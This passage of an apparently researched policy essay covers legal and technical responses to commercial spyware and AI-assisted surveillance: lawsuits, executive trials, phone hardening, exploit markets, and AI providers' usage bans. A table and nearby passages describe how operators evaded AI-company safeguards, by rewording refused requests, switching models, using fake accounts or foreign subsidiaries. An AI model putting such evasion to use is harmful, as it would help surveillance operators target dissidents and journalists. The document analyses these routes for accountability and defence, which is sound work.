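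He acknowledges limits to this approach. NSO is the industry's best-known company, and a suit against an obscure vendor would have less public evidence to use. The cut in damages weakened the deterrent. Companies might also stop suing if their users cared less about privacy or if the companies grew closer to the security services, so he wants companies to supplement public regulators, not replace them.

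Natalie Davidson, whose work Berger draws on, is more suspicious of the companies' motives. She points out that their own business depends on collecting huge amounts of data about people, so restraining spyware also protects their dominance over surveillance. Such lawsuits also help them present themselves as champions of privacy. A judgment against NSO is just as useful to a dissident whatever the motives behind it, but those motives affect which cases companies bring. Meta, for example, has little reason to sue over an attack that doesn't involve its products.

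Berger also overstates one of the legal advantages when he writes that Pegasus must compromise a company's servers to work. An operator can send a link by ordinary text message, as happened to Al-Masarir, or deliver spyware through an advertisement. In those cases, the platform may be unable to show that its own servers were compromised.

Sasson, defending the vendors, objects that these lawsuits punish companies for abuses that governments committed. He notes that when operators used Graphite in Italy, WhatsApp wrote to Paragon rather than the Italian government. His objection is weaker in the case of NSO, which installed the spyware itself.

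### When there is no break-in

WhatsApp won because NSO had misused WhatsApp's servers. Hamilton accepted the view that the federal law is "best understood as an anti-intrusion statute". On that reading, it is poorly suited to lawsuits over AI profiling that uses material obtained without hacking.

In an earlier case, Power Ventures persuaded Facebook users to hand over their login details, then used those details to copy Facebook's data. Facebook won a permanent injunction, which the Ninth Circuit upheld. But in a 2022 case between LinkedIn and the data company hiQ Labs, the Ninth Circuit distinguished data behind a password from data "available to anyone with a web browser". Hamilton wrote that NSO would have had a stronger argument against an injunction if it had wanted only publicly available data.

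| How the operator gets the data | Example | Platform's likely claims |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks phones through the platform's servers | Pegasus in 2019 | Anti-hacking law and contract |
| Uses fake accounts or other people's logins | Avatars offered to police in El Salvador | Contract, and perhaps anti-hacking law |
| Copies public posts | S2T's profiling platform, apparently | Contract, if the company accepted the terms |
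| Buys location data | Webloc | Probably none |
| Searches the state's own records | Lakana 360 | None |

Platforms have the best chance of winning lawsuits against profiling companies that use fake accounts. In January 2023 Meta sued Voyager Labs, a company that sold social media analysis to police, alleging that it had used fake accounts to scrape (automatically copy) Facebook users' data. It is unclear whether the case has produced a judgment. A platform could make the same claim against Cobwebs, which promoted software for managing "virtual agents". Cobwebs' products now belong to Penlink, an American company, so a plaintiff would not have to fight for years over jurisdiction as WhatsApp did.

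Contract claims are weaker against companies that copy public posts. X, formerly Twitter, sued two nonprofit organisations that had scraped tweets to study hate speech, and lost in the lower court. At a Ninth Circuit hearing in September 2026, one judge questioned X's claim for contract damages, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. Another doubted that the organisations could be liable for publishing true information. The court may still rule for X, but a platform suing a profiling company could face the same question about damages. Copying a few thousand posts costs the platform almost nothing, even if the police later use them to arrest the people who wrote them.

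The case also shows why making scraping easier to punish is risky. Researchers copy public posts to study propaganda and harassment, and a rule that let X stop a surveillance company could also let it stop researchers. A narrower rule could prohibit anyone from collecting posts to profile people for their politics or religion, whether or not the posts were behind a password. Platforms could then sue over such collection, but they would have to prove its purpose.

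An AI company could also sue a vendor that builds a surveillance tool on its model, because doing so breaks the company's terms of use. Anthropic would have records of the requests it connected to S2T. But S2T could demand in court to know how Anthropic made the connection. Like WhatsApp, Anthropic would then have to choose between losing the case and revealing methods that would help other operators avoid detection. Suing a Chinese police unit would be even harder, because a government agency could claim the immunity that the courts denied to NSO.

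## Lawsuits and prosecutions on behalf of victims

People whose phones NSO's customers hacked have had much less success in court than WhatsApp. Some sued the vendor and some sued the government behind the attack, while victims of other companies' products asked prosecutors to charge those companies' executives. Results depended heavily on where they sued. An English court awarded one victim about £3 million, while American courts have so far dismissed all three suits by individuals against NSO that Berger identified.

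### Suing vendors in the United States

Between June 2020 and November 2021, Pegasus infected the phones of staff at El Faro, an independent news outlet in El Salvador, at least 226 times. According to *Judge dismisses spyware case brought by Salvadoran journalists targeted with Pegasus* (Smalley, 2026), the attacks became more frequent in the days before El Faro published major investigations. El Faro's co-founder Carlos Dada and his colleagues sued NSO in California in November 2022 under the same anti-hacking laws that WhatsApp had used. They wanted the court to make NSO delete the stolen information and name its customer.

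Two rules make it difficult to bring such a case in the United States. Under the rule of personal jurisdiction, a court can judge a defendant only if their conduct has a sufficient connection with the place where the court sits. Under the doctrine of *forum non conveniens* ("inconvenient forum"), a court with jurisdiction may still decline a case that a foreign court is better placed to hear. Judges consider where the witnesses and evidence are and which country has the stronger interest in the dispute, and they give more weight to the plaintiff's choice of court if the plaintiff lives in the United States.

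A judge dismissed the El Faro case under the second rule in March 2024, calling it "entirely foreign" and noting that NSO accepted that it could face a lawsuit in Israel. The Ninth Circuit revived the case in July 2025 because the judge had treated all the journalists as foreigners, although some lived in the United States. On 30 September 2026 the lower court dismissed it again. Smalley reports that the court found the journalists had not shown it had jurisdiction, although they argued that the attacks had used infrastructure in California. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which represents them, plans to appeal. After almost four years, no court hearing the case has considered whether NSO broke the law.

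Francesco Corallo, a businessman living in the Caribbean, lost his case against NSO in a similar way. He alleged that an operator had hacked his iPhone through Apple's Californian servers using FORCEDENTRY, the attack over which Apple sued NSO. The court dismissed the case in September 2024, calling his claim about the servers speculative and legally insufficient. Eight months earlier, the same district court had let Apple's lawsuit proceed. The outcomes differed mainly because Apple is based in California and owns the servers, while Corallo had no connection with the state.

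Hanan Elatr Khashoggi, the widow of the murdered journalist Jamal Khashoggi, claimed a stronger connection with the United States, saying that both of them had lived in Virginia. She sued NSO there in June 2023, alleging that Pegasus had infected her phone and that information from it had helped Saudi Arabia track and kill her husband. The judge rejected NSO's claim to immunity but dismissed the case that October, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in May 2025. It found that her complaint did not say clearly enough where and for how long she had lived in Virginia during the surveillance, and that she had not adequately alleged that NSO itself, rather than Saudi or Emirati officials, had targeted her.

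She could have supplied the missing dates herself. But only NSO and its customers knew exactly who had operated the spyware, and a plaintiff usually gets access to records that would show this only after a court accepts jurisdiction. Future victims can allege in their first complaint that NSO installs Pegasus and extracts the data itself, as evidence from the WhatsApp case suggests.

Suing individuals may also help, since an executive who lives in or visits the United States is easier to bring before an American court than a foreign company is. The Saudi activist Loujain AlHathloul has sued the spyware maker DarkMatter and three of its former executives, according to EFF's *AlHathloul v. DarkMatter Group* (2022).

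### Secret cases in Israel

American judges have repeatedly said that Israel is the better place to sue NSO. Berger searched an Israeli court database and press reports to see how such cases fare there, and found four cases against NSO or its export licences. Gag orders covered most of the documents, so he also interviewed the lawyers who had brought the cases.

In 2017 Eitay Mack asked the Supreme Court, on behalf of a member of parliament, to revoke the licence to export Pegasus to Mexico. The public part of the judgment is a single sentence dismissing the petition. In 2019 he represented 30 petitioners, including members of Amnesty's Israeli branch, who wanted to stop all of NSO's exports. A court rejected their petition in July 2020, a year before the Pegasus Project published its findings. The court kept the full judgment secret but released a short version praising the Defence Ministry's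 "high level of sensitivity to human rights concerns". Mack calls the public version "embarrassing" and says the ministry wanted it released.

Alaa Mahajna represents victims seeking damages from NSO. A court has put the case of five Mexicans on hold. His other client, Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident in Canada who was close to Jamal Khashoggi, sued in 2018 for about 600,000 shekels. A judge refused to dismiss the claim in December 2019, but the court ordered Abdulaziz to pay NSO 30,500 shekels in costs after he lost a request for an injunction. When Berger spoke to Mahajna in February 2025, the case was still in the early stages of discovery, partly because the Attorney General had intervened over which documents NSO could disclose. Mahajna said that "ordinary people cannot handle lawsuits like this".

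Four cases are a small sample, and both plaintiffs' lawyers have an interest in describing the courts as hostile. Berger does not conclude that Israeli courts can never help a victim. But none of the cases had produced damages or a public finding about what NSO did, which weakens the assumption that Israel is an adequate alternative forum. An American judge who sends a case there could let the plaintiff return if the Israeli court stalls or keeps the whole case secret. This would not help plaintiffs like Corallo, because a court without jurisdiction over NSO cannot take the case back.

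### Suing the government that spied

Governments are generally immune from lawsuits in other countries' courts. Britain's State Immunity Act of 1978 makes an exception for death, personal injury or damage to property "caused by an act or omission in the United Kingdom". Ghanem Al-Masarir relied on this exception when he sued Saudi Arabia in 2019. Saudi Arabia claimed immunity, but a High Court judge rejected the claim in August 2022. Saudi Arabia won permission to appeal, then lost the appeal without a hearing because it did not provide the money the court had demanded as security for Al-Masarir's legal costs.

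Saudi Arabia's default left the legal question open for other victims. The UK Supreme Court answered it in a case brought by two Bahraini activists living in Britain, Saeed Shehabi and Moosa Mohammed. They allege that Bahrain infected their computers with FinFisher's spyware from about 2011 and that they suffered psychiatric harm when they found out in 2014. Bahrain argued that its agents had acted from abroad. The court's *The Kingdom of Bahrain (Appellant) v Shehabi and another (Respondents)* (2026) summarises the ruling of 27 July, in which three of the five judges found for the activists. The majority held that hacking a computer in Britain is an act in Britain wherever the hacker is, and compared it with setting off an explosion by remotely controlled drone.

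Lord Leggatt disagreed. He thought an agent who types commands in Bahrain acts in Bahrain, and only the effects occur in Britain. He also found no example of a state denying immunity when the foreign agent was outside its territory, so he thought the ruling put Britain in breach of international law. The majority replied that Parliament had deliberately left out any requirement that the agent be present in Britain.

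*U.K. Supreme Court Opens Door for Spyware Victims to Sue Foreign States* (Anstis, Krapiva and Pundyk, 2026) lists at least four other spyware claims against Bahrain, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Rwanda that raise the same issue. American courts have interpreted US immunity law as requiring the whole wrong to take place on American soil, which blocks most suits over hacking from abroad. Shehabi and Mohammed still have to prove at trial that Bahrain hacked them and that this made them ill. Al-Masarir won without a contested trial on these points, so his success is a poor guide to their chances.

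The exception also requires an injury, and the award depends heavily on the victim's income. About £2.88 million of Al-Masarir's award, or 95%, was for past and future lost earnings, mostly from YouTube. Saini awarded £100,000 for the psychiatric illness and £500 for the injuries from the assault. An exile who became just as ill but earned nothing from activism would receive a small fraction of what Al-Masarir did.

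There is no public sign that Saudi Arabia has paid. It had already ignored orders to pay £150,000 and £180,000 towards Al-Masarir's legal costs, and Saini expected Al-Masarir would have to enforce the judgment abroad. In a statement released by Leigh Day, Al-Masarir said he hoped Saudi Arabia would comply without further enforcement. English law generally protects a foreign government's property unless the government uses it for commercial purposes, so his lawyers cannot seize an embassy building. They would need to find an asset that the Saudi state itself owns and uses commercially, and persuade a court to let them take it.

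### Trials of executives

On 26 February 2026, an Athens court convicted four people over Predator: Tal Dilian, Sara Hamou, former Intellexa executive Felix Bitzios, and Yiannis Lavranos, whose company Krikel allegedly bought the spyware. The court was the first to sentence a spyware executive to prison, according to John Scott-Railton of the Citizen Lab. The Record's *Intellexa founder, three others sentenced to 8 years in prison* repeats Greek reports of more than 90 targets, while ICIJ counts 87. The targets included ministers, journalists, prosecutors and opposition politicians.

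Each defendant received a sentence of 126 years and eight months. Greek law caps the time served at eight years because the offences were misdemeanours. The court suspended the sentences pending an appeal, with a hearing due in December. Dilian calls the verdict incompatible with the evidence and denies responsibility for how governments used the technology.

No Greek official has been convicted. In July 2024, Supreme Court prosecutors cleared the intelligence service and political officials, a decision that Human Rights Watch's *Greek Court Finds Spyware Executives Guilty* criticises because a European Parliament investigation had found evidence of their involvement. Dilian says Intellexa sold only to governments, which is hard to reconcile with the Greek government's claim that it never bought or used Predator. If both were true, a foreign government would have hacked much of the Greek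 elite, including ministers.

The trial has reopened the question of who gave the orders. The court sent the file back to prosecutors, and a prosecutor asked for an espionage investigation of the four defendants and eight other people, according to Amnesty International's *Greece* (2026). In July, Zacharias Kesses, the lawyer for the journalist Thanasis Koukakis, asked the Supreme Court to reopen the archived wiretapping case, according to Κοντοπούλου's *Νέο αίτημα στον Άρειο Πάγο για ανάσυρση από το αρχείο της υπόθεσης* (2026). Koukakis has also taken his case to the European Court of Human Rights, according to Dnews' *Greek Predator Spyware Case Moves to European Human-Rights Court* (2026).

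The criminal case has also helped victims seek damages. The Straits Times' *Greek wiretapping victims sue spyware firm Intellexa for damages* (2026) reports that eight people have sued Intellexa and 13 individuals, including Dilian, for €1 million each. Ντάφλος (2026), in *Predator*, gives a slightly lower total of €7.6 million and a hearing date of 7 April 2027. Most of the targets have not sued, and Dnews' *Ζαχαρίας Κεσσές «NB Daily»: «Μην κάνεις μήνυση και εδώ είμαστε»* (2026) reports that Kesses has spoken about the silence of the 87. A serving minister or intelligence officer has obvious reasons not to sue over a scandal that implicates the government.

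A French case has moved much more slowly. In October 2011, two human rights organisations filed a criminal complaint in Paris over Amesys's sale of an internet monitoring system to Gaddafi's Libya. Libyans told investigators that the regime had tortured them after reading their messages. In June 2021, investigating judges charged executives with complicity in torture. In France, judges decide only after bringing such charges whether to order a trial.

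The Amesys case is nonetheless the closest precedent for AI targeting tools. Amesys's system did not break into phones, so the anti-hacking laws that WhatsApp used would have been little help. The charge concerned what the customer did to people it found with the system. A vendor whose software picks out dissidents could face the same accusation, though prosecutors would have to show that its managers knew abuse was likely and that the software contributed to it.

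### Money, names and evidence

| Route | Money for victims | Who has been identified | Evidence made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| US suits against NSO | None | No customer | Little, because courts dismissed the cases early |
| Israeli cases | None | No customer | Almost none |
| English suits against states | £3 million awarded, no known payment | Saudi Arabia | Detailed judgment on how the hacking worked |
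| Athens trial | None yet, civil suit due in 2027 | Four businesspeople, no officials | Trial record, now with prosecutors |
| Paris investigation | None | Amesys executives | Some, through the victims' lawyers |

Suits against states have produced the clearest findings for individual victims, but they work only where the law lifts state immunity. If Saudi Arabia paid Al-Masarir's award of about $4 million, it would spend twice what NSO's 2016 price list implied for hacking 110 phones. An operator that hacked 110 people and paid one such award would roughly triple its bill. But a government that never pays has little to fear beyond embarrassment, and most targets don't live in Britain.

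Criminal trials put more pressure on the people who run vendors. Scott-Railton told The Record that a conviction in a European court exposes Dilian and the others to extradition from many countries and will make banks avoid them, even if they flee. That may frighten executives more than a fine on a company they can close. The known Predator attacks in Angola and Pakistan took place before the verdict, so it is too early to see any effect on the spyware's use. An acquittal on appeal would remove much of the threat.

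### What a profiled person could sue over

AI profiling leaves no traces on a phone, so the target seldom learns of it. In English law, that alone can defeat a harassment claim because, as Saini noted, covert surveillance becomes harassment only once the victim finds out.

Immunity would be a problem as well. If a Chinese security bureau used computers in China to compile a dossier on an exile in London from her public posts, China would probably keep its immunity. The Supreme Court's majority relied on Bahrain's alleged interference with computers in Britain, and the bureau would not have interfered with any British device. Anstis and colleagues point out that Lord Leggatt also observed that exposure of private information falls outside the exception to immunity unless the victim also claims an injury or damage to property.

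People profiled by European governments have a better chance. In *Wieder and Guarnieri v. the United Kingdom*, the European Court of Human Rights held that British surveillance of people abroad had taken place in Britain, where the agencies worked. By the same reasoning, an exile in Canada whom Hungarian intelligence had profiled could bring a case against Hungary. The court has also ruled on the use of an AI tool against a protester. In 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a prosecuted activist. Police apparently used facial recognition to identify him from images on Telegram and then to find him in the metro. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the court held that this had violated his rights to privacy and free expression, and awarded him €9,800 in damages.

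Russia had already left the court's jurisdiction, so Glukhin had little prospect of being paid. His case is more useful for how the court handled proof. The police never admitted using facial recognition, but the court accepted that they had, partly because Russian law did not require them to record its use. If other courts followed this approach, an agency could not defeat a claim just by keeping no records.

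Data protection law lets Europeans complain to regulators about the company that supplies the tool. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection to information about political opinions and to biometric data used to identify people. Regulators in several countries have fined Clearview AI, an American company that built a facial recognition database from images on the internet. The Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024, but Clearview has no office in the EU and disputed the regulator's authority, which made the fine hard to collect. The GDPR does not cover national security work, and its special protection for political opinions has an exception for information that people have clearly made public themselves. A profiling company would cite that exception to justify analysing an activist's posts.

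An Illinois biometric privacy law lets people sue companies that collect their faceprints without written consent. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to stop selling its database to most private companies in the United States, and to public bodies in Illinois for five years. Police forces in other states could remain customers. In 2025 a judge approved a second settlement that gave the people in the database a 23% stake in the company, then worth about $52 million, because Clearview could not afford a large cash payment. The victims therefore gain if the company does well. The law exempts contractors working for the state's public agencies and does not cover written posts.

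People can also use free speech law to sue the agency that conducts the surveillance. In October 2025 three American unions, representing car workers, communications workers and teachers, sued the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security over a programme that they said used AI to monitor visa holders' social media for disfavoured opinions. They asked the court to stop the programme, not to award money. The main obstacle to such suits is a 1972 Supreme Court ruling, in a case about Army surveillance of protesters, that people cannot sue merely because the existence of surveillance makes them afraid to speak. Plaintiffs therefore need to show a concrete injury, and the unions pointed to members who had changed what they posted or stopped taking part in union activity.

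A trial can reveal how a government chooses its targets. Academics sued the US government over its attempts to deport foreign students and scholars for pro-Palestinian activism. At the trial in July 2025, an ICE official testified that analysts had worked through a list of more than 5,000 people, many of them named on Canary Mission, an anonymous website that publishes profiles of activists. The judge ruled for the academics that September. They could sue because the government had arrested people publicly. To sue, people whom an agency only watches would need a law requiring it to log its searches and notify them afterwards.

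## Closing technical routes and refusing service

Lawsuits over spyware have taken years, and few victims have won anything. A phone maker can fix a flaw within weeks, and an AI company can close an operator's account in a day, without asking a court or a government. But the vendor or agency can still look for another way in or another supplier.

### Patching and hardening phones

When Apple or Google fixes a flaw, the fix protects every phone that installs the update, whichever government was exploiting it. But spyware vendors prepare for patches. According to the Atlantic Council's *Hackers using AI just found a 'zero-day.' The spyware industry is watching* (2026), NSO reportedly kept several zero-day exploits and switched between them as companies patched them. A patch may therefore interrupt its customers only briefly, and it doesn't protect people whose phones no longer receive updates.

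Hardening makes whole groups of flaws harder to exploit. In 2022 Apple introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional iPhone setting for people at high risk. It blocks most types of message attachment and turns off some complex web functions, leaving attackers fewer places to look for flaws. In September 2023 Apple confirmed to the Citizen Lab that the setting blocked BLASTPASS, a zero-click attack that installed Pegasus. Help Net Security's *Coruna* (2026) describes an iPhone hacking kit, apparently resold to criminals, that does not run on phones where it detects Lockdown Mode. The kit's makers may have feared that a failed attack would expose their exploits.

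Lockdown Mode protects only people who know about it and accept a less convenient phone. A journalist who receives documents from strangers may need the attachments it blocks.

Apple introduced Memory Integrity Enforcement with the iPhone 17 in September 2025. Many exploits make a program read or write memory it should not touch. The new phones attach a secret tag to each piece of memory and stop a program that uses the wrong tag. This protection is always on. Apple tested the system against spyware attacks from the previous three years. It expects exploit chains, in which each exploit gets past one more barrier, to become "significantly more expensive and difficult to develop and maintain", CyberScoop reports.

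That is the manufacturer's own forecast, and attackers can also exploit flaws other than memory errors. *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Google's annual review (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), attributes only about 35% of the zero-days exploited in 2025 to such errors. That figure covers all kinds of software, and the share on phones may be higher.

The new protection also requires a new phone. Apple (2025) promised 1,000 iPhone 17s to civil society organisations for people at risk. The leaked Pegasus list contained more than 50,000 numbers, so the donated phones would cover fewer than one in fifty of them.

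### What exploit prices show

If hardening works, exploits should become more expensive. Brokers advertise what they will pay for them. Schneier on Security's *Prices for Zero-Day Exploits Are Rising* carried an article that interpreted the January 2019 increases as a sign of both growing demand and greater difficulty. The table combines brokers' offers with figures from 9to5Mac, Recorded Future and *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026). AI research agents did much of the work on the last of these, so it is less reliable than the others.

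| Date | Broker | Top offer for an iPhone takeover |
|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | Zerodium | $500,000 |
| September 2016 | Zerodium | $1.5 million |
| January 2019 | Zerodium | $2 million |
| September 2023 | Operation Zero (Russia) | $20 million, cut to $2.5 million in August 2025 |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | $5–7 million |
| 2025 | Advanced Security Solutions (UAE) | $20 million, for any smartphone |

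From Zerodium's first price list to Crowdfense's in 2024, the top offer rose 10- to 14-fold. But in September 2019 Zerodium cut its offer for a one-click iPhone exploit from $1.5 million to $1 million. Its founder said iPhone exploits had "flooded" the market (9to5Mac, 2019).

Brokers' advertised prices don't establish what they pay, which the researcher Max Smeets told Tech Monitor is hard to know. According to Hacking Team's leaked files, the company paid researchers in instalments, which it could cancel if the exploit turned up in use elsewhere. In a recent criminal case, Peter Williams, a former manager at an American defence contractor, received $1.3 million for eight exploits he had stolen and sold to Operation Zero, or about $162,500 each. The case does not show that the advertised prices are fictitious, because a thief has little bargaining power and a single exploit is worth less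 than a complete chain.

Higher exploit prices burden small vendors more than large ones. A $5 million exploit chain costs about $83,000 per customer for a vendor with 60 customers, the number NSO reported in 2021, but $1 million per customer for a vendor with five. Hardening therefore probably keeps small firms out more effectively than it weakens established ones.

Higher prices may also reduce the number of people hacked. Recorded Future expects operators to reserve Predator for high-value targets because its licences are expensive. An obscure activist would benefit, but an opposition leader would still be worth the money. Pegasus operators hacked the rector of Belgrade's university in 2026, after a decade of rising prices.

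### Counting zero-days

Google publishes a yearly count of the zero-days it has found attackers using. Mandiant, a security company Google owns, counted 81 for 2021, a record at the time. Charrier and colleagues report 100 for 2023, 78 for 2024 and 90 for 2025. Over the same three years, zero-days in mobile operating systems fell from 17 to 9 and then rose to 15.

Google attributed 42 of the 90 zero-days exploited in 2025, including 18 definitely or probably to spyware vendors, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026). Computer Weekly's *Spyware suppliers exploit more zero-days than nation states* (2026) counts only firm attributions and gives 15 for vendors and 12 for governments' own hacking groups. This was the first year in which Google attributed more zero-days to vendors than to these groups.

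The 18 cases are 43% of the attributed zero-days but 20% of all 90. If vendors were also behind every unattributed case, their share of the 90 would be 73%. Their true share is between 20% and 73%, provided the 18 attributions are right.

Investigators usually attribute an exploit by comparing its code with code from earlier attacks, examining the software it installs and the servers it contacts, and considering who the victims are. These clues can mislead. Recorded Future cites a 2024 report that a Russian state hacking group may have used the same exploits as Intellexa and NSO. An investigator who saw only the exploit might have blamed one of those vendors.

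The yearly total of exploited flaws is a poor measure of whether phones are getting safer. Charrier and colleagues note that several chains discovered in 2025 used three or more flaws. If attackers used five chains of two flaws each one year and five chains of three the next, the total would rise from 10 to 15, even though the number of ways into a phone had stayed the same and each had become harder to build. Researchers also recovered more complete chains in 2025 than before, which raised the total further.

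The kinds of software attacked are more informative. Browsers accounted for less than 10% of the zero-days in 2025, far below their share in 2021 and 2022, and Charrier and colleagues think browser hardening is working. But attackers have also become better at hiding, and some have shifted to the operating system or hardware underneath the browser, which is another case of displacement.

### AI that finds flaws

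AI can now find software flaws quickly and cheaply, which helps both the companies that fix them and the vendors that exploit them. CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of flaws on its own. Anthropic chose not to release the model publicly. Reports of newly found flaws in all software rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*.

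Attackers have benefited too. In May 2026 Google reported the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to build a working zero-day exploit. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), errors probably spoiled their attack, and the software's maker fixed the flaw after Google's warning. The target was a web-based administration tool, which is much easier to attack than an iPhone.

The cost of searching for flaws is falling fast. Xint, which sells AI security testing, ran publicly available models on software containing a critical browser flaw absent from their training data. *The falling cost of a hack*, Xint's report, says the best model failed to find the flaw after 25 hours and $350. Eight months later, in September 2026, a model found it in 13 minutes for $4.24. The testers knew this one flaw was there, and a spyware vendor needs a reliable chain of several, but the trend suggests that holding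 back the strongest model gives defenders a head start of months rather than years.

More discoveries have not yet brought a matching rise in attacks. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) found evidence of real attacks on 14 of 1,061 flaws that AI tools had discovered, or 1.3%. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) concludes from the same data that attackers were no more or less likely to exploit these flaws than others. Spyware attacks could be missing from such figures because vendors have a strong incentive to keep the flaws they exploit secret.

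Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Its researchers attribute the increase to attackers quickly exploiting dangerous flaws, not to many new zero-days, Greig writes. AI makes it easier to work out what a fix repaired by comparing the program before and after it. People who update late, or whose phones get no updates, are therefore at greater risk even if zero-days become scarcer.

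AI's effect on spyware vendors' costs depends on whether the price of exploits falls faster than their useful life. d'Antoine (2026), who works in the offensive security industry, argues in *Introducing the Half-Day* that exploits in heavily examined software now have shorter and less predictable lives, because somebody else's AI may find the same flaw. Suppose a vendor pays $5 million for an exploit chain that works for a year. If AI halves the price but the chain lasts only three months, the vendor needs four a year and pays $10 million. If it lasts nine months, the yearly cost falls to about $3.3 million.

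The Atlantic Council expects the second result, arguing that cheaper exploits would let new vendors enter the market and make existing ones harder to ruin with sanctions. The essay *Vulnerabilities and exploits where are we headed* describes the opposite possibility, in which defenders find nearly all flaws, including those in new code before its release, and attackers run out of zero-days. That depends on whether each new generation of models finds subtler flaws that the last one missed. For phones, it also depends heavily on how many people receive the fixes.

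### Rules, bans and borders for AI tools

An AI profiling tool doesn't need to exploit a software flaw, so there is nothing to patch. A company that hosts the model on its own servers can refuse service instead. Anthropic's usage policy prohibits tracking people's location or communications without their consent and identifying content for a government to censor. OpenAI's policy prohibits profiling people to infer sensitive attributes. Companies enforce such rules by training models to refuse requests, searching usage for signs of abuse and closing accounts.

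| Measure | How the company enforces it | What customers did |
|---|---|---|
| Usage rules | The model declines a request | Reworded it or used another model |
| Account ban | Staff investigate and close accounts | Moved to open-weight models |
| Limits by country or owner | Checks on location and ownership | Used foreign subsidiaries or fake accounts |
| Withdrawal of cloud service | The company disables subscriptions | Moved the data elsewhere |
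| Licence terms on an open-weight model | Legal action, if the developer learns of the breach | Ignored the terms |

A refusal may not even delay an operation. The Chinese police user in OpenAI's February 2026 case asked ChatGPT to plan a propaganda campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused, but weeks later the user returned with requests showing that the campaign had gone ahead. CyberScoop reports that the group had probably used a different model.

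Account bans work better against unfinished products. Anthropic closed the account connected to S2T while the platform was still a pilot. A vendor in that position has to find another model, adapt its software and test the results again, though this might take a competent team only weeks.

Companies also restrict who may have an account. The Atlantic Council reports that OpenAI blocks access from China and Hong Kong but serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it can enforce its protections. Google allows access in Singapore and Hong Kong under its usage policies. The companies set these restrictions mainly to protect trade secrets and national security, and operators can evade them. In June 2026 Anthropic accused Alibaba of using about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to train its own models on nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude. If a company can open that many fake accounts, it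 will be hard to keep out an intelligence office that needs only a few dozen.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In August 2025, *The Guardian*, working with the magazine *+972* and the Hebrew-language outlet *Local Call*, reported that Israel's Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on a vast scale in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. One source said that when officers wanted to arrest someone without a good reason, they looked for an excuse in the recordings. The surveillance targeted a whole population, most of whom were not dissidents, but the same system can easily be used for political repression.

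Microsoft opened a review, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's Defence Ministry. Smith wrote that Microsoft did not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft's privacy commitments to customers barred the reviewers from reading the unit's data, so they relied on the company's own business records, which supported parts of the reporting, including the storage in the Netherlands.

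The withdrawal came 50 days after the first article. According to *The Guardian*, the unit had moved its recordings out of the Netherlands within days of publication, and intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. The unit lost a supplier and some AI services but apparently kept the recordings.

Microsoft would probably not have acted when it did without the leaks and the protests by its employees. Cloud companies promise not to look at customers' data, so they are less able than chatbot companies to discover abuse themselves. A public review also gives the customer warning and time to leave. A company could suspend the service while it investigates, but this would sometimes cut off a customer that had done nothing wrong.

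### Models beyond recall

Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model from an agency that has downloaded it. Developers often attach conditions to such models but cannot see who breaks them. Meta's policy for Llama 2 prohibits espionage, yet Russia's FSB chose that model for its Pauk project. The Chinese police teams in OpenAI's February 2026 case had reportedly tried DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose developers are in China and would have trouble refusing the police.

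Companies that host models still control access to the strongest ones, but this matters more for spyware than for profiling. Finding flaws in a well-defended phone may take the best model available, whereas every surveillance case in Anthropic's September 2026 report involved models below the company's top classes. A somewhat weaker open-weight model can already summarise and translate a critic's posts.

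The companies also hold logs of operators' requests, the source of most public evidence about AI targeting. This gives them a reason to delay closing an account when they notice abuse. Watching for another week might reveal the agency behind the account and more of its targets, but the model would keep helping to profile people in the meantime. A sensible compromise would be to block the harmful requests immediately, preserve the logs, and close the whole group of accounts once investigators have identified it.

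Speed is the remaining advantage of refusing service. A provider can stop a service worldwide in minutes, while an export authority would first have to establish that its rules apply. The effect lasts only until the operator switches to another model.

### Companies judging governments

Refusing service leaves private companies to decide which governments are abusive. Their executives are unelected, their evidence is mostly secret, and an agency they wrongly accuse may have no way to appeal. The companies also have a financial interest in the decision, since refusing a major government customer may cost them a large contract.

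The spyware trade is a warning here, because NSO also vetted its own customers and promised to cut off abusers. AI companies are better placed to keep such a promise, since they can see requests on their own servers and few of them depend on surveillance agencies for most of their income. But they become less independent as their government contracts grow.

Companies can't avoid the decision, since continuing to serve an agency after learning that it profiles journalists is also a choice. They can make the decision less arbitrary by prohibiting conduct rather than judging governments. A rule against selecting people for surveillance because of their politics, religion or journalism would apply equally to a police force in Texas and a security bureau in China. An independent panel with access to the logs could review each suspension of a government customer within 30 days, while the service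 stayed off.

The rule would be hardest to apply to a company's own government. After Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. A panel's finding would not prevent such retaliation, but it would make it harder for a government to dismiss a refusal as one executive's political opinion, and for a company to ignore abuse by its best customer.
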